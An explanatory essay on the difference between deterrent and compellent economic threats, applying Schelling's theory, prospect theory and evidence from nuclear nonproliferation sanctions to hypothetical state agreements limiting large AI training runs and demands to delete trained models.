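# Economic threats before and after a violation: deterrence, compellence and AI agreements

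## Deterrence, compellence and sanctions: the basic ideas

Economic coercion is the use of threatened or actual economic harm to change what another state does. A deterrent threat is meant to keep a state from doing something it has not yet done, while a compellent threat is meant to make it act, by stopping, undoing or handing over something. Suppose a group of states has agreed to forbid AI training runs above a certain size (no such agreement is known to be in force), and suspects one country of planning such a run. If the group threatens to shut that country out of its markets should the run begin, the threat is deterrent. If the country finishes the run anyway, the group can threaten the same penalty unless it deletes the model, which is a compellent threat.

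Patrick Bratton's review of the scholarship on coercion, *When Is Coercion Successful?* (2005), notes a general assumption that compellence is harder to achieve than deterrence. In writing on sanctions, the state or coalition that makes the threat is called the sender, and the state it threatens is called the target.

### Schelling's distinction

The distinction comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He coined "compellence" for threats that push an opponent into action, because "coercion" also covers deterrence.

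For Schelling, deterrence and compellence differ mostly in timing and in who has to make the first move. A state that deters announces a penalty or lays a minefield, then waits for the opponent to decide what to do. A state that compels can't just wait, because the opponent can keep what it has by doing nothing. Schelling illustrates this with two cars. A driver who parks across the road leaves the other driver to decide whether to crash. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to go so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent the collision.

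A sender imposes a deterrent sanction if the target does what it was warned not to do. To compel the target, the sender often has to impose the sanction first and keep it in place until the target complies, since starting to inflict it may be the only way to show commitment. A coalition could threaten a total embargo over a planned training run and lose no trade if the threat worked. To get a finished model deleted, it might well have to impose the embargo and bear the lost trade for as long as the target held out.

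In Schelling's account, compellence also needs a deadline. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, as the sender hopes it will, but a target told to act can keep putting it off unless the demand has a time limit. The deadline must leave enough time to comply, but not so much that the target has no need to act. For *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2011) collected 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded a change from another under threat of force. Explicit deadlines were rare, apparently because leaders like to keep their options open. A deadline is therefore better understood as something a sender needs but often fails to set than as part of the definition of compellence. A deadline for deleting a trained model would be hard to choose, because erasing the files takes hours but satisfying outsiders that no copy remains could take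 far longer.

Deterrent demands are also usually clearer than compellent ones. Schelling observes that "stop where you are" is simple, whereas "go back" raises the question of how far. With deterrence, the preparations often show where the line is, as when a garrison is stationed on a border. An agreement that forbids training runs above a stated size has a comparable line, at least on paper. A demand to delete a model has a much less obvious stopping point, since it might also cover backup copies, smaller models that the developer built from the large one, the training code, or even the chips. Schelling suggests that a sender can reduce this confusion by connecting the pressure to the demand. An airline whose planes are harassed in the Berlin air corridor can tell that its Berlin flights are the issue, but if its polar flights are harassed over the same grievance, it is left wondering what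 else the other side wants. By that reasoning, cutting off a country's supply of AI chips is a clearer response to a forbidden training run than a tariff on its steel.

Compliance with a compellent threat is also much easier for others to see. The target of a deterrent threat can always hold back and claim that it never meant to act, and nobody can prove otherwise. Schelling points out that the Soviet Union did not have to concede that NATO had deterred it from conquering Western Europe. But it could not plausibly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Similarly, a government that never begins a training run can say that it had no plans for one, but a government that deletes a model a week after an ultimatum will convince very few people that the deletion was routine.

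Despite these differences, both kinds of threat must give the target a choice, so both need an assurance, a stated or implied promise that the target will be spared if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the person who stops can expect not to be shot. By not shooting, the deterring side shows every day that it keeps this promise. A compelling side that says "move back a mile and I will leave you alone" is asking for trust in advance, and the target may reasonably worry that a demand for a second mile will follow.

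In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States moved from deterrence to compellence. It had warned against installing weapons on the island, but in Schelling's reading some part of that warning was unclear or not credible, and the Soviet Union went ahead. By the time President Kennedy decided to resist, he could no longer rely on deterrence, because the missiles would stay in place unless he acted. He chose a naval blockade. It could not remove the missiles, but it put American ships where they could wait, leaving Soviet captains and their government to decide whether to sail on or turn round. Schelling credits "good fortune" for the existence of a compellent measure with so many of the advantages of a deterrent one, which is a reason for caution in taking Cuba as a model for other cases.

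### Where the line blurs

Some demands combine deterrence and compellence. In an example Bratton quotes about Iraq and Kuwait in 1990, "don't invade" is deterrence and "withdraw" is compellence, but "don't go further" asks Iraq both to stop an act in progress and to refrain from a future one. Schelling treats stopping an act already under way as a partial case of compellence. The sender again has to take the initiative and say when the target must comply, but deciding how much to demand may be easy, because the sender can demand a complete stop. A demand to halt a training run halfway through is also a mixed case.

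Sechser needed a firmer rule to count cases, so he asks whether complying with the demand would change the material state of affairs. In 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Washington had already approved the crossing, but no American troops had crossed yet, so Sechser does not count the warning as compellent. By the same rule, demanding that a government cancel a training run it has approved but not begun is still deterrence.

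Under this rule, a state that overturns the status quo can then count as the one deterring. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet in the Aegean and warning each other to drop the claim. Sechser leaves these warnings out of his data too, because each side had already taken what it wanted and was asking the other only to do nothing. By taking the islet before making its threat, each claimant became the defender of a new status quo. Likewise, a state that had finished training a forbidden model and threatened to retaliate against anyone who interfered would be practicing deterrence.

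Targets may see the starting point differently. Sechser discusses an argument by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein that American threats against China in the 1950s, which Washington saw as defending Taiwan, looked to Beijing like an attempt to force it to accept the country's division. Sechser's material test helps researchers code cases consistently, but it cannot determine how the target government perceives a threat. A state that never accepted limits on AI might see even "do not start" as a demand to give up its existing freedom to build what it likes.

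### What economic sanctions are

Economic sanctions are restrictions that one or more governments place on dealings with another state, or with firms and people in it, for a political purpose. Some restrict trade by banning imports or exports. Others restrict finance. The sanctioning government freezes the target's assets in its own banks, or bars its lenders from doing business with the target. Others restrict access to technology, usually by requiring exporters to get a licence and then refusing to grant it.

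Technology controls are the economic measures closest to AI, and governments already use them, though not to enforce any agreement on training. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get under American licences is the H200, a second-tier chip. The US Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

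A sanction can achieve different things depending on whether it is threatened, imposed, suspended or lifted. A sender that only threatens a sanction has not yet lost anything by it. Once the sender imposes it, both sides usually lose something, because each presumably benefited from the trade that stops. Suspending a sanction pauses its effect but leaves its legal basis in place, whereas a lifted sanction can return only through a fresh decision. Sanctions in force with a demand attached are an instrument of compellence. Suspended sanctions are closer to deterrence, since the target only has to avoid repeating the offence.

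According to Bratton, whether a threat moves the target depends on its credibility and its persuasiveness. Credibility is how likely the target thinks the sender is to carry out the threat. Persuasiveness is how badly the threatened harm would hurt something the target cares about. A threat can have one without the other. Bratton's example is a nuclear threat in a trade dispute, which would be terrifying but nobody would believe. Sanctions often have the opposite weakness, because the target believes the threat but decides it can withstand the harm.

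Schelling gives an early example of economic pressure used to compel. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley, a province in northern Italy that France hoped to annex, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Expelling an ally by force would have been disastrous, and arguing had failed. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. Schelling admired the method because it was slow and undramatic. A supply cut-off does little harm on the first day, so it gives the target no obvious moment to fight back, and the damage builds up only as long as the target holds out. The circumstances were unusually favorable, however. The French army depended completely on American supplies, the demand was very clear, and anyone could see whether the soldiers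 had left.

### What it means to finish a training run

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to input. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Software feeds the model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's outputs. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors built to do many simple calculations in parallel, and a large run can occupy many thousands of them for weeks or months. Engineers measure a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. The finished model is a set of files that are easy to copy, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can use it.

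A completed violation is a breach whose product, such as a weapon or a trained model, already exists when the response begins. AI violations are completed in stages, and after each stage the sender can no longer deter that step but may still be able to deter a later one.

| Stage reached | What exists | What a sender can still deter | What it would have to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips gathered | A data centre able to do the run | The training run | Giving up or dispersing the chips |
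| Model trained | Weights, perhaps in only a few copies | Use of the model | Deletion of the weights |
| Model deployed | A service that firms or armed forces may rely on | Release of the weights | Shutdown of the service as well as deletion |
| Weights released | Copies in unknown hands | The next, larger run | Recovery of copies the target no longer controls |

The order is not fixed. A developer can publish the weights on the day training ends, or rent computing power instead of acquiring chips. Which stage counts as the breach also depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids only large training runs, even a large stockpile of chips does not violate it.

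Schelling notes that if the act to be deterred is irreversible, any failure of deterrence is final, but if the act takes time, the sender may still persuade the target to stop after it has begun. Releasing a model's weights to the public comes very close to being irreversible. Training is slower, which leaves time to respond if somebody notices it.

### AI agreements in December 2026

The publicly reported understandings between governments do not limit AI training. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Trump and President Xi had also agreed, at meetings in Shenzhen, to keep humans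 involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). At the same meetings, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism that the leaders agreed on (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

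Companies have also talked about slowing down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses a proposed slowdown and new commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but company commitments do not bind states. About a week later, in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged that the US and Chinese governments were unlikely to reach a sweeping agreement to slow AI. Within the United States, the firmest control appears to apply to the release of powerful models rather than their training. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the government's control over release as a de facto licensing regime.

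Aaron Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would cap training runs, but no government is known to have adopted it or to have threatened sanctions over a completed run. Any judgement of how well such a threat would work therefore has to rely on draft agreements, technical facts about trained models, and older disputes, many of them over nuclear weapons.

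## Why reversing an act takes a larger threat than preventing it

A government considering a forbidden training run has to weigh the value of the finished model against the cost of building it and the sanctions that might follow. After the run, it faces a different choice, even if the threatened sanctions are the same. A simple example with arbitrary numbers can illustrate the difference.

### The target's calculation before and after

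Let V be the value of the capability to the target, and C the cost of building it. Let S be the harm that sanctions would do to the target, and p the chance, as the target sees it, that the sender will impose them. A target that goes ahead gains V − C and expects to lose p × S. A target that holds back neither gains nor loses anything. It therefore holds back if

*p × S > V − C*

Suppose that V is 100, C is 40, S is 120 and p is 0.6. The target expects sanctions to cost it 72 (pS) and the capability to bring a net gain of 60 (V − C), so the threat narrowly deters it.

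Now suppose the target has built the capability anyway, perhaps because it once thought sanctions less likely. The sender demands that it destroy what it built and threatens the same sanctions if it refuses. The target can't recover the 40 it spent, so C drops out of the calculation, and complying means giving up the full 100. Complying also has a cost H, the embarrassment of backing down in public, and a cost F, the harm from later demands that a first concession might invite. Finally, there is a chance q that the sanctions will hit the target even if it complies. A target that refuses can expect V − p × S. A target that complies can expect to lose H + F + q × S. It therefore complies only if

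*(p − q) × S > V + H + F*

With q at 0.2, H at 20 and F at 15, the left side is 48 and the right side is 135, so the threat that was just large enough to deter the target is far too small to compel it. The sender needed a sanction worth a little over 100 to deter this target, but would need one worth more than 337, over three times as much, to compel it.

The deterrent threat was 12 larger than it needed to be, and the compellent threat is 87 too small, a change of 99. Sunk cost, meaning money the target has already spent and can't get back, accounts for 40 of that change. Doubt about relief accounts for 24, public embarrassment for 20 and fear of later demands for 15. Real disputes could have a very different mix, but here sunk cost alone would be enough to make the threat fail, because even if H, F and q were all zero, the target would be comparing expected sanctions of 72 with a capability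 worth 100.

The target is right to ignore money it can't recover, so it isn't committing the sunk cost fallacy. Before the run, the cost of building helps the sender deter the target, because a target that holds back saves that money. Afterwards, the sender loses this help to the extent that the cost can't be recovered. The electricity and the months of chip time are gone, but the target can still use the chips for something else. If a state stole a trained model instead of building one, C would be close to zero and the gap between deterring and compelling would be smaller, but the theft would also have been harder to deter.

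### When the same sanctions can compel

Compellence can still succeed in this model. Suppose the sanctions are already in force, so the target no longer doubts that the sender will impose them (p = 1), and the capability has lost most of its value to the target (V = 30). The left side is now 96 and the right side is 65, so the target complies.

| Situation | Sanctions the target expects to avoid | What the target would give up | Result |
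|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | 72 | 60 | Holds back |
| After the act, sanctions only threatened | 48 | 135 | Refuses |
| Sanctions in force, capability still worth 100 | 96 | 135 | Refuses |
| Sanctions only threatened, capability worth 30 | 48 | 65 | Refuses |
| Sanctions in force, capability worth 30 | 96 | 65 | Complies |

Both changes are necessary. With sanctions in force, the target will give up the capability only if the capability's value falls below 61. The target must also believe that relief is reasonably likely. Even in the last row, it would refuse if it thought there was more than about a 46% chance that sanctions would continue after it complied.

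A trained model could lose value to the target because newer models overtake it or because a new government sees less use for it. If newer models have overtaken it, the sender may also gain less from its deletion, since it poses less danger than it once did. But if the target's needs have changed and the model is as dangerous as ever, a smaller threat can secure a deletion that is still valuable to the sender.

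S in this calculation covers only future sanctions. A target can't recover what it lost during two years of an embargo, just as it can't recover what it spent on the training run. Those losses are therefore no reason to comply, except as evidence of what the sender is prepared to keep doing.

The sender can also give the target more reason to comply by asking for less or offering more. *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy, 2008) reviews the work of the political scientist Alexander George, who studied cases in which states tried to make others stop or undo something. George concluded that these attempts were more likely to succeed when the coercing state cared more about the outcome than its opponent did. He argued that a state could help create this imbalance by demanding only what was essential and combining threats with rewards. In the table's third row, the target's reason to comply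 falls short by 39, so a reward worth 40 would close the gap.

Rewards could encourage states to build forbidden capabilities in order to sell them back. With these numbers, that would be unprofitable, because building the capability and then surrendering it costs the target 99 in all, including the risk that sanctions continue. But a state that planned the sale from the start might not mind backing down in public, which would lower its costs.

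### What the sender pays

When a deterrent threat works, the sender only has to watch the target, whereas with an embargo meant to compel, the sender loses trade for as long as the target holds out. At 2 a month, the sender has lost 48 after two years, whether or not the target has changed course.

A compellent threat can also cost the sender little if the target gives in straight away. *Optimal Compellence* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023) cites political scientist Daniel Drezner's argument that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. But the targets still refusing when sanctions start will therefore tend to be the stubborn ones, so the sender bears the highest costs where it is least likely to succeed.

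The sender's costs also affect the target's decision. If the target expects the sender to tire of the embargo after six months, S covers only six months of harm. A government with a finished model may reasonably conclude that it only has to outlast the coalition against it.

### Punishing after the fact

The sender has to carry out a deterrent threat only after it has failed to prevent the act. Before a training run, a coalition wants the other government to believe that the run would lead to an embargo. Once the run is over, the coalition has to decide whether imposing the embargo is still worth the lost trade.

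Suppose the embargo would cost the coalition 30. Getting the model deleted would be worth 100 to it, but the embargo has only a one in ten chance of succeeding. The expected benefit is 10, so a coalition that cared only about reversing this violation would keep trading. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that looks best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to act.

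The difficulty of compellence can also weaken deterrence, because the target can anticipate it. In the example, deterrence works only if the target puts the chance of sanctions above 50%. If the target realizes that the coalition will gain little from punishing a finished run, and lowers its estimate from 60% to 40%, the expected cost of sanctions drops from 72 to 48. That is less than the net gain from building, which is still 60, so the target goes ahead.

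A sender may have reasons to punish a violation other than reversing it. It may want to warn other states or slow the target's next project, or it may have agreed to rules that impose sanctions automatically. These reasons still apply after the sender has given up on reversal, so they make the original threat easier to believe.

### Losses weigh more than gains

So far, the target has weighed losing something worth 100 the same as gaining it, which most people don't do. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses count for more. Levy uses it to explain why compellence is harder than deterrence. A target that obeys a deterrent threat passes up a gain, whereas one that obeys a compellent threat accepts a loss. People also tend to take bigger risks to avoid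 losses than to make gains. A government told to delete its model has to choose between a certain loss and a gamble on sanctions that may never come, and this tendency makes the gamble more attractive.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people weigh losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains on average, with a 95% probability that the true average is between 1.820 and 2.102. Some researchers have found much lower averages.

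With the weight rounded to 2, deterrence becomes easier in the example. Sanctions are a loss, so they now count for 144 instead of 72, against a forgone gain of 60. A sanction worth just over 50 would now be enough, instead of one worth over 100.

The effect on compellence depends on whether the target has become used to the sanctions. In the table, the target gives up a finished capability in only one case. If the target in that case has adjusted to life under sanctions, it sees relief as a gain worth 96 and surrendering the capability as a loss, which now counts double, at 130. It refuses, and compellence fails where it had worked before. If the target still feels the sanctions as a continuing loss, relief also counts double and it complies.

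Levy reports in an earlier article, *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, that experiments suggest people get used to gains immediately and to losses more slowly. In these experiments, people who had just been given an item typically wanted about twice as much to give it up as others would pay for it. If governments are similar, within days of finishing a model a state could start treating it as something it can't give up, so a faster response from the sender would do little to prevent the attachment. But the state would also adjust slowly to sanctions, so they would still hurt as losses for some time. Levy also notes that money already spent tends to influence leaders' decisions, although in the simple model it should not. A government that has spent heavily on a training run may therefore value the result even more than V suggests.

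It is unclear how far prospect theory applies to governments. Levy thinks the laboratory findings are fairly secure but has more serious doubts about applying them to international politics. The theory describes individuals making choices in simple, structured settings, whereas a decision to delete a strategically important model would involve many officials trying to anticipate another state's moves. The theory also doesn't explain how people choose their reference points.

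This last gap matters because a different reference point can cancel the advantage of deterrence. In Levy's example, a state that has recently lost territory usually keeps measuring gains and losses from the old border, so it sees being deterred from taking the land back as accepting a loss. A government that never accepted limits on AI could likewise see holding back as a loss, and so could one that is falling behind a rival and sees the forbidden run as a way to catch up. In the numerical example, the sanction needed to deter such a government would go back up to 100.

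### Baldwin's objection

A critic could object that the distinction between deterrence and compellence is only a matter of wording. David Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) pointed out that anyone can restate a deterrent threat as a compellent one, and vice versa. One could talk of compelling the Soviet Union to do anything except launch a nuclear attack, or of deterring South Africa from continuing white minority rule. Similarly, "delete the model" could become "do not keep the model", which sounds like deterrence.

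Rewording the demand, however, doesn't change the calculation. The target has still spent the 40, it still has a capability worth 100, and everyone will still see it back down, so the comparison is still 48 against 135. Baldwin is right that a threat's wording doesn't make it easy or hard, but whether the target has already acted may still matter.

Baldwin's deeper objection is that "easier to deter than to compel" is a truism. People tend to speak of deterrence when they want to prevent something that was unlikely anyway, such as a nuclear attack, and of compellence when they want to bring about something unlikely, such as the end of white rule in South Africa. Deterrence then naturally succeeds more often, because its tasks are easier. In Baldwin's favorite counterexample, anyone can obey the compellent threat "Breathe or I'll shoot", but nobody can obey the deterrent threat "Don't breathe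 or I'll shoot" for long.

Comparing success rates is not enough to show that compellence is harder than deterrence. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts the historical success rate of compellence at 35%, but the rate could be low just because states save compellent threats for difficult cases. The example avoids this problem because the outcome the sender wants is equally unlikely both times. Without a threat, the target would certainly build the capability and would certainly keep it once built. The target, the capability and the threatened sanctions are also the same, yet the target is much harder to move after the act. Baldwin could reply that the later task is simply harder. That is true, but the model also explains why finishing the act makes it harder.

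Those reasons don't apply to every demand. If building cost nothing, backing down caused no embarrassment or further demands, and relief was certain, the comparison would be 72 against 100 in both conditions. *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* argues more generally that standard expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability, predicts no difference between deterrence and compellence unless some outside factor systematically makes one of them harder. A demand that a developer keep filing safety reports it already files would be compellent in form but very easy to meet.

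Baldwin also questions whether assurances are a bigger problem for compellence than for deterrence, noting that a blackmailer has trouble making believable promises whichever kind of threat he uses. The simple model assumes that a target is safe from sanctions if it holds back. If the target instead saw the same 20% chance of being sanctioned anyway, holding back would save it only 48, less than the 60 it could gain by building, and the deterrent threat would fail. A coalition that sanctions a country on suspicion, or for unrelated reasons, therefore risks losing its power to deter.

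In a footnote, Baldwin allows that psychologists might have better arguments than Schelling's for distinguishing deterrence from compellence. Loss aversion is one such argument, since it would make compellence harder even if all outside factors were equal. *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* reports experimental findings that support it. Deterrence took less effort than standard theory predicts, and compellence took more. As the stakes and the threatened costs grew, the relative effort needed fell substantially for deterrence but only slightly for compellence. If that pattern holds for states, the gap would be widest in the highest-stakes disputes.

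### Leaders, citizens and the sender's motives

The simple model treats the target as a single person. Bratton points out that a government is made up of many officials, some of whom have usually staked their careers on the policy the sender objects to. Baliga and Sjöström use a somewhat more realistic model, which divides the target into a leader and a representative citizen.

In the model, a major power wants a smaller state to give up something, such as a weapon. The major power is either a Dove, which will leave the smaller state in peace once it has disarmed, or a Hawk, which will exploit its weakness. The smaller state's leader knows which type it is facing, but the citizen doesn't. The leader also gets a benefit from the weapon that the citizen doesn't share, such as prestige or a firmer grip on power. The major power can use targeted sanctions, which hurt the leader, or comprehensive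 sanctions such as a trade embargo, which hurt the citizen.

Once the sanctions are in place, the citizen decides whether to attempt an uprising. If the uprising succeeds, the state disarms. Otherwise, the leader decides whether to disarm. The sender then chooses whether to exploit the result, and it can't commit in advance not to.

A Hawk always exploits a disarmed state, and being exploited is assumed to be worse than any sanction, so the leader never gives in to a Hawk. This assumption seems reasonable when the demand concerns a state's main means of defense, but less so for minor demands. In the simple model, facing a Hawk would mean that F is too large for any sanction to outweigh. A leader facing a Dove gives in only if the private benefit of the weapon is smaller than the cost of the targeted sanctions.

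The citizen would like to disarm for a Dove but not for a Hawk. An uprising is therefore risky, and the citizen rebels only if the embargo hurts enough and the leader seems unlikely to make the right decision otherwise. Harsher targeted sanctions make the leader more likely to give in to a Dove, which brings the leader's interests closer to the public's. The citizen then trusts the leader's judgment more and has less reason to rebel. Baliga and Sjöström explain the "rally round the flag" effect as a sensible response to limited information, one that doesn't depend on a feeling of solidarity.

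As a result, adding more sanctions can backfire. To illustrate the paper's formulas with numbers, suppose the citizen sees a 30% chance that the sender is a Hawk. For the citizen, exploitation is worth −100, peace with a Dove is worth 30, and the harshest possible embargo is worth −20. The leader's private benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and targeted sanctions can lower the leader's payoff by at most 50. Used alone, full targeted sanctions would persuade the leader to give in to a Dove half the time. To provoke an uprising with the embargo, the sender would have to reduce the targeted sanctions to about 31, so that the citizen no longer trusted the leader to give in. This would be worth doing only if an uprising had more than about a 27% chance of success. The embargo therefore makes more sense against a country where public pressure can change policy, and targeted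 sanctions against a secure autocracy.

Knowing more about the leader can even hurt the sender. If everyone knows that the sender can tell how much the leader values the weapon, the citizen will expect a Dove to use targeted sanctions whenever they would work. The citizen is then more likely to take an embargo as a sign that the sender is a Hawk, which makes an uprising harder to provoke.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that sanctions cost the sender nothing up to a fixed limit, so their model leaves out the monthly cost that makes compellence expensive. They also study only conduct already under way, and don't compare compellence with deterrence. Their result about Hawks is more striking because even sanctions that were free for the sender, certain to be imposed and certain to end on compliance would not persuade a leader who expected to be exploited afterwards.

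A coalition that demanded the deletion of a powerful AI model while its own members kept similar ones would face this difficulty. The target's leaders would have to judge whether the coalition wanted the limits to apply to everyone or wanted to keep its advantage, and the public would have even less evidence to judge by.

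## What the data say about preventing and reversing

If finishing an act makes it harder to undo, sanctions should have a better record of preventing forbidden programmes than of ending them. Nuclear weapons are the best test, because the United States has threatened or imposed sanctions over them for decades, against allies as well as enemies.

### Sanctions against nuclear programmes

The most direct evidence comes from the political scientist Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), which combined a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of American sanctions over nuclear weapons. He concluded that since the late 1970s these sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programmes, but have been ineffective at halting programmes already under way.

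The late 1970s matter because Congress had by then passed laws committing the United States to sanction states that took certain steps toward a bomb. Before that, an ally could reasonably hope that Washington would ignore such steps. In the earlier calculation, the laws raised p, the target's estimate of the chance of sanctions. S, the harm those sanctions would do, varied with how much a state relied on American trade, aid and troops. Miller therefore expected the threat to deter states that relied heavily on the United States but to have little effect on others.

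Since the policy began, dependent states have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They did not show the same restraint in earlier decades, before anyone threatened them, which helps rule out the possibility that they were simply more peaceful.

The number of new programmes also fell sharply. Brown University's research profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but afterwards only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) attributes most of the decline to the threat of sanctions. The number of programmes the threat prevented is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many states would otherwise have started one.

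Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes that have already begun. Miller extended his earlier work in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which found that sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 such cases, or about 14%, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include sanctions against South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The rate is imprecise because there are so few cases. If the 22 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 33%.

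Miller explains both results with a selection effect. Leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a weapons program. Those with a lot to lose don't start one, so the states that do are mostly ones that sanctions can't hurt much, or that want the weapon badly enough to accept the harm. Fuhrmann compares this to speeding fines. The drivers who get tickets are the ones the fines failed to deter, so anyone judging the fines also has to count the drivers who slowed down.

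In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons or, once they had a weapons programme, to succeed. This is surprising because reactors produce plutonium and give a state trained engineers, both of which help in building a bomb. Miller suggests that foreign suppliers and safeguards make secret work easier to detect, and that these states have more to lose from sanctions, but he describes the evidence for these mechanisms as preliminary. A country whose AI industry runs on imported chips would be exposed to sanctions in a similar way.

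### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan did stop under American pressure. Both faced serious military threats, so neither wanted the bomb merely for prestige. But both relied heavily on the United States for defense. South Korea had a treaty alliance, and American forces kept tactical nuclear weapons on its territory.

Fuhrmann attributes their change of course to timing. Both governments started their programmes before the American laws of the 1970s, when they had little reason to expect sanctions. Once the threat became credible, they faced a risk they probably wouldn't have taken had they known about it from the beginning. Miller's thesis likewise concludes from Taiwan's case that a credible threat can stop a programme if the state depends on the sender and had underestimated the chance of sanctions.

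A state can also underestimate how much sanctions will hurt. It may expect to lose only American trade, for example, and then face penalties from many countries at once. According to Fuhrmann's summary of the book, this kind of misjudgment helps explain why Iraq backed down after sanctions, and why Iran did at least temporarily.

These cases suggest that a sender should ask what response the target expected when it began. A government that started a forbidden training run because it thought nobody would respond may change its mind when somebody does. But one that expected an embargo has already decided that the model is worth it, and will probably give in only if the embargo is worse than it expected.

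South Korea and Taiwan are less informative about completed violations, because neither had finished a weapon. In the earlier example, the capability cost 40 to build. A target that stopped after spending 25 would save the remaining 15, but one that had finished would save nothing by stopping. South Korea and Taiwan also gave up the prospect of a weapon, rather than a weapon they already had.

It is also unclear how much sanctions contributed. The United States intervened to stop or limit the transfer of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce the material for a bomb, to both countries. That made their programmes harder to complete as well as costlier to continue. A government's behaviour also doesn't always show what it believed. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points out that Taiwan may have believed earlier American threats and carried on anyway, either because it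 feared that Washington would abandon it whatever it did, or because it hoped to keep the programme secret. Miller agrees that more internal documents from the target governments would strengthen the book, but many remain classified.

### Other explanations for the decline

Other changes in the 1970s could have reduced the number of new programmes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970. In the middle of the decade, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to restrict sales to states that might want a bomb. Fuhrmann suspects that comparing the years before and after 1976 may attribute some of the treaty's effect to American laws, and Macdonald has a similar concern about the suppliers' group.

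Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the sanctions laws did not. This is only modest evidence, since six years is a short time for a treaty to influence states, and several of those that most worried the United States had not yet ratified it. He also tested treaty membership and dependence on the United States together in a statistical model, and each significantly reduced the odds that a state would pursue nuclear weapons.

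His argument about the suppliers' group is more persuasive. Export controls should have restrained importers whatever their political alignment, especially as the Soviet Union belonged to the group. Yet since the late 1970s no state firmly aligned with the United States has started a nuclear weapons programme, while some others have. American protection can't easily explain the difference either, because South Korea already had that protection when it started its programme.

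Jayita Sarkar questions whether the threat was as credible as Miller assumes. The Carter administration used waivers to keep supplying India with nuclear fuel after Congress passed a nonproliferation law in 1978. The United States also largely ignored Pakistan's weapons programme while it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven, but notes that after 1964 the United States threatened and punished proliferators, including its allies, far more often than before.

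The exemptions are awkward for Miller's theory, because any government could see from Pakistan's treatment that sanctions were not certain. A moderate chance of sanctions may be enough to deter a state with a great deal to lose. Or dependent states may have held back partly for other reasons, in which case Miller gives the laws too much credit.

Andrew Coe argues that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep all other countries from acquiring the bomb because, if Washington had let its friends have it, Moscow would have done the same for its own, and both superpowers would have ended up worse off. If he is right, American sanctions could succeed only because the Soviet Union was also holding its partners back. An AI agreement enforced by the United States alone would lack that support if China were willing to supply the chips or train the models.

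Coe also doubts that rewards are less effective than sanctions, as he takes Miller to argue. American offers failed with France and Pakistan, but both expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped, so the offers gave them no reason to stop. Miller denies making such a sweeping claim and says rewards did matter with Iran.

These objections concern how much of the decline in new programmes the threat of sanctions can explain, and don't undermine the finding that sanctions rarely stop ongoing ones. Bell et al. (2023) explain American success by sanctions and other factors. They argue that American military, economic and nuclear-industry power changed the incentives of states considering a bomb, and that a domestic consensus made American commitments believable over the long term.

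### How often other threats succeed

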